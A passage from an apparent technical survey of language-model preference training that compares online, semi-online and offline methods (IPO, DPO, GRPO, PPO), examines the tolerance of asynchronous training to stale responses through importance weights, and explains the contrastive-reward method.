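Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) dealt with this problem in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same loss in both arms of their experiment. Their models were small by current standards.

Their loss was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Both losses depend on how far training has shifted the balance between the winning and the losing response:

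$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while IPO's is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1, the main setting in the experiment, this is 5, so the winner becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely relative to the loser as it was at the start. The policy moves less when judges disagree. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, IPO's best $h$ is 1, which multiplies the preferred response's relative likelihood by 2.7, compared with 58 for DPO.

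The experiment used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. An 11-billion-parameter preference model learned from the human choices and then relabelled every pair. The rest of the experiment treated its labels as the gold standard.

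The policies had 770 million parameters. In the offline arm, the policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a second 770-million-parameter model, the proxy, first learned to predict the gold labels from the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy chose the better one, and the policy trained on that pair before generating more.

Tang and colleagues measured quality as the policy's win rate against a strong fixed opponent, judged by the gold model, and plotted it against the KL divergence from the SFT policy. The win rate rose and then fell for both online and offline policies, as Gao and colleagues had found for PPO. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their lead was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

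The design favoured the offline arm in two ways. The offline policies learned from gold labels, while the online policies learned from the proxy's imperfect predictions of those labels. The researchers also tried several learning rates, values of β and run lengths for offline training, but only one configuration for online training.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

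**Coverage.** A policy that changes throughout training produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this range explained the difference in performance, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them, first in the original order and then shuffled. Training in the original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, since the same starting point and the same data lead to the same updates.

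The shuffled dataset had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, and therefore the same coverage. Training on it still did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets. Shuffling removes only the match between the policy and the responses it is learning from at that moment, so this match must account for much of the online advantage. The match doesn't have to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where even the fully shuffled pairs brought the policy close to the online result. Training on shuffled pairs isn't a practical substitute for online training, because collecting the pairs requires an online run.

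The researchers tested whether low-quality stored responses were holding offline training back. They had the final online policies, which had very high win rates, write new pairs for the same prompts, then labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the SFT policy.

In theory, offline IPO should produce a policy that beats whichever policy wrote the data. The theory assumes that the data policy gives every possible response some probability, but a well-trained policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses. Training can then bring the loss to zero with almost no effect on what the policy writes. For example, suppose the SFT policy would write either response in a pair about once in a trillion tries. If training makes the winner 148 times as likely and leaves the loser's probability unchanged, the IPO loss for that pair falls to zero,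 but the policy would still write the winner only about once in 7 billion tries.

Further tests support this reading. The researchers paired responses from the SFT policy, the online policy after 800 updates and the same policy after 4,000. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT policy. Neither better responses nor a greater contrast within a pair made up for distance from the starting policy. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on all of that dataset's responses and so already wrote similarly.

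A policy can also classify response pairs, by predicting that the response with the larger rise in log-probability is the winner. The proxy did this better than the offline policies, with 70–90% accuracy on its training data, while theirs peaked at about 70%. More accurate policies did not write better responses, which suggests that accuracy was not the bottleneck. Online policies classified the stored pairs no better than chance but still wrote better responses than the offline policies.

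The probabilities help explain why. In every run, the dataset's winning responses became less likely than they had been under the SFT policy, and their probabilities fell furthest in offline training. Offline policies often learned to rank a pair correctly by making both responses unlikely, the loser more so than the winner. An online policy trains only on responses it is currently likely to write, so changing their probabilities changes what it writes.

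The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data, which probably contributed to the eventual fall in the online win rates.

The researchers also replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate only the better of two responses (best-of-2). Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report, but on Chatbot Arena offline training was level or slightly ahead. Training on the shuffled pairs now did about as well as the online run, so with this loss, coverage explains the gap fairly well. Perhaps order matters less here because imitation always raises the probability of a good response, whereas IPO can also reduce its loss by lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer writes.

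Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, trained with the same proxy, reached higher win rates both online and offline. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly as size increased. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed much faster, so coverage may account for more of the difference in large models. Extending that trend to today's far larger models would be a guess.

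### From offline to online in steps

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, repeated the comparison in 2025 on a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added cases between offline and online training. They mainly varied the synchronisation interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. The interval is 1 in online training and infinite in offline training, where the original model writes all the responses.

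Even the offline arm therefore learned from the starting model's own responses, which are a favourable kind of fixed data, judging by Tang and colleagues' tests. The experiment isolates the value of keeping the responses up to date.

The model trained on two tasks. For general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and DPO used pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

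| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | – | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7% | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

GPT-4 judged the responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and the win rates are corrected for length. Standard errors in the table are between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and a little over half on Math500. Semi-online training achieved nearly all of it. On maths, there was no detectable loss in performance even when the copy of the model generating the responses was up to 100 updates old.

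The maths checker compares answers with a known solution, so a reward model's bias towards long or polished responses can't explain the gap there. The maths comparison has a flaw, though. The researchers updated the reference policy along with the copy in the semi-online and online DPO runs but kept it fixed in the offline run, so the semi-online and online policies could move further from the starting model. On general instructions, the reference policy stayed fixed in every run, and the gap was even larger.

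Online DPO also beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval, but that ranking may depend on the setup. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared on-policy versions of DPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of similar size and got their best overall results with GRPO.

On-policy training was still hard to keep stable. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser helped, perhaps because Adam otherwise makes full-sized updates even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. Training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use on general instructions.

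Two other failures involved length. When the researchers trained on maths without updating the reference policy, responses sometimes collapsed to a very short length and accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so the policy could learn to write short responses whether or not they were correct. On general instructions, responses grew longer because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses and the policy exploited this. The researchers worked around this by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward.

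Online DPO on general instructions alone also lowered accuracy on Math500, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and general instructions together instead raised it to 57.3%.

### Where can the gain come from?

The online advantage in Tang and colleagues' experiment is puzzling, because the proxy's labels on fresh responses added no information about preferences beyond what was already in the offline policy's training pairs.

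*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF with a reward model arrive at the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the true optimum. This holds no matter how many comparisons there are or what they cover.

They then tested for the gap in practice by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in both arms. For the on-policy arm, they trained a reward model of the same design on the same pairs. The policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and DPO trained on the ones with the highest and lowest scores. Both arms used the same number of updates and the same settings. The on-policy arm did better over three random seeds, even after a long effort to tune the offline arm. A further round of on-policy training also improved a policy that had already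 finished offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the stored pairs did.

Swamy and colleagues call this arm online, but the policy wrote all the summaries at the start of a round. The result therefore supports learning from the model's own responses more than it supports refreshing them continually. A variation of the experiment also supports this interpretation, because offline DPO roughly matched the first on-policy round when the stored pairs were summaries written by the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners.

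Swamy and colleagues tested several possible causes of the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra on-policy samples make optimisation easier. The KL penalty can't fully explain the difference, because both arms used the same regularisation. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and on-policy training searches only among policies that do well by such a rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies.

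The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Separate reward models also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO policies did, in line with Tang and colleagues' finding. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis.

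### When stored responses do better

What a model can learn from its own responses is limited if nearly all of them are bad. Zhao and colleagues point out that online preference training improves the choice among responses the model already produces, but can't by itself uncover good behaviour that the model almost never shows.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and on-policy responses on five models. Each model trained with DPO on either its own responses or stored ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many different models. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after one round. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the starting model's responses to the stored ones.

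| Starting model | Before | After stored responses | After own responses | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Only Llama-3, which had already been through extensive training, gained more from its own responses. The last column gives an easy rule of thumb, which is to train on the stored responses first if a preference model usually favours them. The rule fits all five rows, but the results for the three weakest models differ by only a point or two at very low win rates, so most of the evidence for it comes from Llama-3 and Zephyr.

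Sun and colleagues also tested why the stored responses helped Zephyr. They had Llama-3 write response pairs that were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. Zephyr gained 5.4 points from these, about as much as from its own responses (5.6) and far less than from UltraFeedback (12.7). Variety therefore seems to matter more than quality for a weak model. After a round of training on the stored pairs, Zephyr too gained more from its own responses.

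This can be reconciled with Tang and colleagues' results. Their SFT model had already trained on every response in the datasets, so it could already write most of what was in them. Zephyr had much more to learn from UltraFeedback.

Stored responses from a single other model are less promising. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses by a smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed the same or fell slightly. Training on EuroLLM's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to whether the responses were EuroLLM's own rather than to their quality, because the results were similar whichever outside model supplied them.

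The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in a single codebase by training Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems (GSM8K). At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0%, which was 8.9 points above offline DPO (49.1%) but only 3.6 points above the best offline method, plain imitation of stored solutions (54.4%). At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO.

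On MATH, a harder test that the models had not trained on, five of the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, with GRPO fourth. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mainly affects how reliably a model follows the answer format of the task it trained on. Two other on-policy methods did much worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, one of them scoring only 5.2%, so using fresh responses does not guarantee good results. Li ran no on-policy methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is a serious omission because the ranking of the offline methods reversed between those sizes.

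### What the comparisons leave unequal

None of these studies gives offline and on-policy training the same total amount of computation. Tang and colleagues compare policies at equal KL divergence, and Swamy and colleagues at an equal number of updates. Neither measure includes the computation needed to write and score new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 processors to generate responses, in addition to 32 for training. A developer who trains offline could use the saved computation for more data or a larger model, and the experiments don't show whether that would work better than on-policy training.

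The comparisons also differ in their reward models. Tang and colleagues expect a better reward model to widen the online lead, since the reward model limits how much online training can improve the policy. Ivison and colleagues found that the benefit varied by task. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, PPO's accuracy on school maths rose from 53% to 58%, but the average over all 11 benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

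The Meta experiment used an existing reward model to score new responses throughout online training. The online policy was therefore trained on judgements that the offline policy didn't receive, as it would be if people kept labelling its latest responses. In each of the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, all the preference information for both arms came from one set of preference pairs. These two experiments are stricter tests of on-policy sampling itself, while Meta's is closer to the choice facing a developer with a good reward model.

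Many of the results also depend on ratings from a GPT-4 model, and on-policy training could be better at finding responses that such a judge rates highly. Swamy and colleagues checked for this by measuring, without a judge, how well each policy fitted the human preference data, with a penalty for KL divergence. On-policy training still did better. Together with the maths results, this makes it unlikely that judge bias explains the whole gap, though it may well inflate the AlpacaEval figures.

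Cost is the main reason to look for a compromise between fixed and on-policy responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes one in which the model writes a single batch of responses before DPO begins and the developer mixes them with existing data, so no judge is needed during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) does something similar for research agents, which are expensive to run during training because they search for information over many steps. Its SFT model attempts each task several times, and pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four comparisons. After filtering, this produced about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. Both datasets are fixed, but they start close to the policy that learns from them, the property that helped offline training most in Tang and colleagues' tests.

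## How out of date can the responses be before training suffers?

Fully on-policy training leaves expensive hardware idle, because the processors that update the policy wait while others write responses, and those wait during the update. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed both stages while training a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths. Writing a batch took 12.2 seconds and learning from it took 12.8, so with some overhead each step lasted 25.5 seconds. Running both stages at once on separate processors cut the step to 15.1 seconds, but the model then always learned from responses written by its previous version.

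This is called asynchronous training. Long reasoning responses have made it more attractive, because a synchronous system has to wait for the slowest response in every batch. Developers often split a large batch into parts and update on each, or send new weights to the sampler (the copy of the policy that writes the responses) only every few updates, so the lag can grow well beyond one update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that sending weights less often would also make it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

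Generating a long response can span several weight transfers, so different versions of the policy produce different parts of it. By the rule of thumb in *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, a system with 4,096 responses in progress and batches of 1,024 uses about four versions per response. A system can also save time without lag. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes one that overlaps generation and training while staying strictly on-policy.

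### The importance weight

Suppose an older policy μ wrote the responses and the current policy is π. The update needs an average over π's responses of some quantity $f(y)$, such as the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns this into an average over the responses that are available:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

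If version 500 of the carpet assistant recommended blotting in 20% of its responses and version 550 does so in 40%, each blotting response from version 500 counts double. The correction is exact on average, as long as μ gives some probability to every response π could produce.

A language model writes one token at a time, so $w$ is a product of the token ratios $\rho_t$ that appear in PPO, and small differences between the policies compound. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 1/152.

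In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose each is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The weights still average exactly 1, but the average squared weight is $1.01^{500}$, which is 145 again. Half of the responses have weights of about 0.08 or less, only about one in eight has a weight above 1, and a few have enormous ones. The average therefore depends mostly on those few. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size of a batch of $B$ responses:

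$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all $B$ responses have equal weights, the ESS is $B$. Four responses with weights of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of 1.06, so they are little more useful than one response. In the example with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the ESS of a large batch is about 1/145 of its size. The variance of the update grows as the ESS falls, because it is roughly the variance of an average over ESS responses instead of $B$.

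Some mismatch remains even without any lag, because developers usually generate responses and train the model with different programs, which compute slightly different probabilities. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each token ratio into two factors, one for the difference in software and one for the age of the policy. The software mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because the two programs may select different parameters.

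### Per-token ratios, clipping and truncation

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token with its own ratio alone. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba derive when this is legitimate. With $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$, the weight of the whole response is

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

if all products of two or more δs are small enough to ignore. Under that approximation, the per-token update is the correct one. For 50 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the approximation gives 1.5 and the true weight is 1.64. For 500 tokens it gives 6, and the true weight is 145. The bias comes from what a single ratio leaves out, namely whether the current policy would have written the text before that token and would continue in the same way after it.

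Clipping adds another bias, because the tokens it removes from the update are among those whose probabilities differ most between the two policies. With a long lag, many tokens are outside the clipping range before the policy begins to learn from the batch. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), no fixed range works well then, because a narrow one blocks learning on most tokens and a wide one lets the most outdated tokens influence the update too much. PPO's clipping is also one-sided, so if a token in a bad response has become much more likely since the old policy generated it, its large ratio stays in the update.

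Truncation keeps every response but caps its weight. With a cap of 8, for example, a response with a weight of 145 counts as 8. This lowers the variance but gives too little influence to responses that the current policy has become much more likely to produce. Developers can also mask responses whose weights exceed a limit, which discards them completely and can leave very little to learn from.

Zheng and colleagues tested some of these remedies on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Importance weights alone gave the most stable on-policy training. When they made several updates per batch, they also needed clipping and a technique that makes the model reuse the same experts during the update. That technique has its own bias, because the policy it trains differs slightly from the one that would choose its experts freely.

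### Delay with a learned reward model

Noukhovitch and colleagues provide the main evidence on delay in RLHF itself. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons and evaluate the results. In each round, they generated $N$ batches of 512 responses from the policy, then updated it once on each batch. At $N = 64$, the last update in a round used responses that were 63 updates old, and the run of 256 updates had four rounds.

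PPO's win rate was similar at $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ and fell as $N$ rose to 64. However, all the runs had about the same win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Delay slowed the policy's progress along this curve of win rate against KL divergence, but it does not seem to have made reward hacking worse in itself.

The effect of delay depended heavily on the loss. PPO was the best method without delay but lost much of its advantage when responses were delayed, as did RLOO, a simpler method without a critic. Online DPO tolerated delay best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. It trains on two responses per prompt, but that can't fully explain its tolerance, because imitating the better of two responses did not work well with delay. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the preferred and rejected response helps.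 DPO's loss also has no importance weight that could become extreme.

Out-of-date responses hurt larger policies less. With online DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy ended close to its best result even at $N = 64$, while the smallest policy was far from its best at $N = 16$. A larger reward model allowed the same win rate at a lower KL divergence but did not make out-of-date responses less harmful.

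The researchers chose a lag of only one update for their full-scale runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and had GPT-4o compare its answers with human-written ones. The chatbot trained with online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with or without the lag, up from 31.8% before training. The one trained with PPO won 53.0% without the lag and 52.6% with it. The lag shortened online DPO training by 28% or 38%, depending on which of the paper's two sets of timings is used, and PPO training by 12%.

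When generation is slower than training, developers may use the spare training time for extra updates on the same responses. In the summarisation experiments, this raised the win rate of the two smaller models, but their policies drifted further to reach the same win rate. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also found that repeated passes over the same responses were more disruptive than several updates on different parts of a fresh batch.

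### What happens before a collapse

Most later work uses tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with responses up to 10 updates old, capping the weight of each whole response at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. Soon afterwards, the KL divergence between the sampler and the policy rose sharply, and accuracy fell abruptly. They saw the same pattern on school maths and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown.

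The order of events alone doesn't establish the cause, since a policy that is already drifting too fast would also produce uneven weights. Better evidence comes from a remedy that acts on the effective sample size. Huang and colleagues' method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap and multiplies the learning rate η by a factor that depends on the current batch:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{(\mathrm{ESS}/B)_{\text{current}}}{(\mathrm{ESS}/B)_{\text{on-policy}}}}$$

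VCPO scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective share of the batch, so if that share falls to a quarter of its on-policy value, the learning rate halves. This follows a common rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. VCPO also uses a baseline designed for weighted responses. Each change improved stability on its own, and combining them worked best.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
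|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 (with tools) | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO reduced the GPU hours for the AIME result 2.5-fold, because each step took a little over half as many GPU hours and the run took 220 steps instead of 300. The difference in accuracy is negligible, as AIME has only 30 problems a year.

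Simpler remedies did worse. On school maths with a lag of 12, Huang and colleagues tried capping and masking with limits of 2 and 8, applied to whole responses, single tokens and a length-adjusted average. None reliably prevented a collapse, and masking whole responses discarded nearly all the responses. A small KL penalty also failed to prevent a collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy. In a competition-maths run, cutting the learning rate to a tenth avoided the worst outcome, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

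A lag of 12 should not be read as a general limit, because Huang and colleagues stress-tested training in the school-maths runs by using older graphics processors, whose numerical mismatches can make even on-policy training collapse. On the 7-billion-parameter model, VCPO remained stable with lags of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. Lags that long had no practical benefit, because the time savings levelled off at a lag of 10.

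### Can an algorithm do without the weights?

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, question whether importance weights are what makes GRPO work on old responses. They study a stripped-down relative of GRPO. For $K$ responses to a prompt, with average reward $\bar r$, it updates the policy in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

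The textbook justification assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. Yao and colleagues reach the same formula without that assumption. They start by looking for the policy that maximises reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. By the formula for the optimal policy, any two responses must then satisfy

$$r_1 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}$$

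They define a loss as the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in the group, and take one gradient step from $\pi_t$. The logarithms are zero at $\pi_t$, and the step is proportional to $g$. The argument holds regardless of where the responses came from.

The update may not lead to the best policy, as a small example in the paper shows. An old policy gives three responses 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, so the average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each response's frequency by its reward minus the average gives pushes of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second-best response gets the strongest upward push because it is common in the data, and the policy converges to it. Fresh samples would correct this, because the average would rise as the policy improved and eventually pass 0.8, after which the update would push the second-best response down.

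In Yao and colleagues' experiments on school maths, removing the importance weights from a clipped algorithm made almost no difference, but also removing the clipping made training collapse. Widening the permitted ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the responses came from the initial model. The paper gives no guarantee of convergence.

This is compatible with *Stable Asynchrony*. Per-token weights within the clipping range are close to 1, so removing them changes little, while the weights of whole responses vary far more. Clipping also uses the old policy's probabilities, so developers still have to record them.

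### The longest delays that did no harm

Several results suggest that maths training without special corrections for lag can tolerate a delay of around 10 updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) got its best results with a maximum lag of 8, and *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found no overall loss in performance when the sampler stayed fixed for 10 iterations. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO was clearly worse than on-policy training at a lag of 16 and collapsed at 32. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a method that controls how closely successive gradients align scored 53.7% at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training.

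The number of updates doesn't fully measure how out of date responses are, though, because a policy changes more in 10 large updates than in 10 small ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models on competition maths, varying both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler. All runs were stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and all collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Near that limit, doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore meant halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

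A lower learning rate can also just delay the failure. With a refresh every 32 updates, a run at a rate of $10^{-7}$ improved at first but collapsed after 320 updates. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, training was still healthy after about 1,400 updates. A test that stopped at update 300 would have missed the collapse.

These thresholds don't transfer between setups. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths with a refresh every 64 updates, at 40 times the product that made the Llama models collapse. Uncorrected GRPO still reached 74–78% accuracy after 100 updates. With a refresh every 96 updates, its accuracy fell to 10–28%, while truncated per-token weights kept accuracy at 76–79%. The result for truncation is impressive, but nearly all the responses in those 100 updates came from the initial model, so it is little evidence about longer training.

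Pan's first version of the comparison gave a different ranking because of mistakes in the setup. The baseline meant to use clipping compared the policy with its own recomputed probabilities, so every ratio was 1 and the clipping never took effect. In a second training program, a queue reused its first batch for 33 updates, after which the truncated method's reward fell to zero. With these errors corrected, the truncated method trained steadily in both programs. Such errors are easy to miss in ordinary logs, so some reported collapses may be due more to the code than to the lag.

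Out-of-date responses can harm training without causing it to collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that early learning was slower when a larger lag was permitted, and in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) GRPO and two related algorithms lost accuracy as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that old responses are still useful. It traces the damage to low-scoring responses, specifically to updates on the text after a token that the current policy has become unlikely to write.

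### From checkable answers to human preferences

The variance of the importance weights depends on the two policies and the response's length, not on the source of the reward, so the same kind of collapse should be possible in RLHF. Shorter responses may make it less likely. With token ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the average squared weight is 145 for 500 tokens but 3.6 for 128 tokens, the length limit in Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation runs.

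The maths results are weaker evidence about response quality when a reward model does the scoring. A program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, so an asynchronous run that matches synchronous accuracy really does perform as well. With a reward model, an asynchronous run could match the synchronous score while its responses got worse. Huang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which is riskier when the reward can be hacked.

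In Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online experiments, a 100-update interval worked on maths but was too unstable with a reward model. This gives some reason for caution, though the two setups also differed in other ways. The best evidence for a safe delay with a learned reward is their success with a 10-update interval and the one-update lag in the 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Both delays are far shorter than the 128 updates at which VCPO still worked on maths.

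## What is a contrastive reward, and how is it computed?

The contrastive-reward method also uses old responses, but only to compute their average score, which it subtracts from the reward of each new response. Shen and colleagues proposed it in March 2024 as a small change to PPO.

### The algorithm

The first two steps take place once, before training. The other two repeat throughout training.

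1. The SFT model writes $k$ responses to every prompt that training will use. Shen and colleagues tried one, three and five, and used five for their main results.
2. The reward model scores these baseline responses, and the developer stores the average for each prompt: $b(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j r(x, y_j^{\text{base}})$.
3. The current policy writes a new response $y$, and the same reward model scores it. The contrastive reward is $r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$.
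4. PPO updates the policy with this reward and the usual KL penalty, at β = 0.05.

PPO keeps its critic, so the method subtracts two baselines, the stored average and the critic's prediction. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so it first predicts raw scores and has to learn to predict rewards with the stored average subtracted.

Sampling the baseline responses before training saves time because each update then has to wait only for the new responses. Many processors can also work through the prompts independently. Sampling early doesn't affect the baseline responses, since the SFT model doesn't change during training.

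Sampling in advance still increases the total amount of generation. If training uses each prompt once, with one new response, five of every six responses come from the advance sampling. The extra computation is easier to justify when several runs share the stored scores. *BASIS* (2026), a method for training models on maths, also samples and scores reference-policy responses before training. Its experiments reused them across three training objectives and three ways of weighting the data, which kept the overhead well below 5% of each experiment's training time.

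### An example with two prompts

Suppose the carpet assistant trains on a question about red wine, which the SFT model answers fairly well, and one about dried paint, which it answers badly.

| | Red wine | Dried paint |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five SFT responses | 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 | −1.6, −1.3, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4 |
| Stored average | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Score of the new response | 2.5 | −0.2 |
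| Contrastive reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The wine response has a much higher raw score, but the paint response has a higher contrastive reward because it improves more on what the SFT model usually writes. Shen and colleagues call the subtracted term a penalty, but it raises the reward when the prompt's average is negative.

The method subtracts the same number from the reward of every response to a given prompt, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Like any offset that depends only on the prompt, the subtraction also doesn't change the optimal policy, so it can only affect how training reaches that policy.

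Subtracting the same number from every score would not have reversed the order. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code for RLHF subtracts a single mean from every score and divides by a single standard deviation, both taken from a calibration dataset. With a mean of 0.5, the two responses would get 2.0 and −0.7 before the division.

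### The rescaling factor λ

Shen and colleagues started from the PPO implementation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which they say divides each reward by a running standard deviation of the rewards. In their runs this standard deviation kept growing, so the rewards shrank and the policy learned more slowly. They got better results without the division.

Removing it left another problem. Contrastive rewards are usually smaller than raw scores, and Shen and colleagues compare the effect to a lower learning rate. They therefore multiply each contrastive reward by

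$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } r_c}$$

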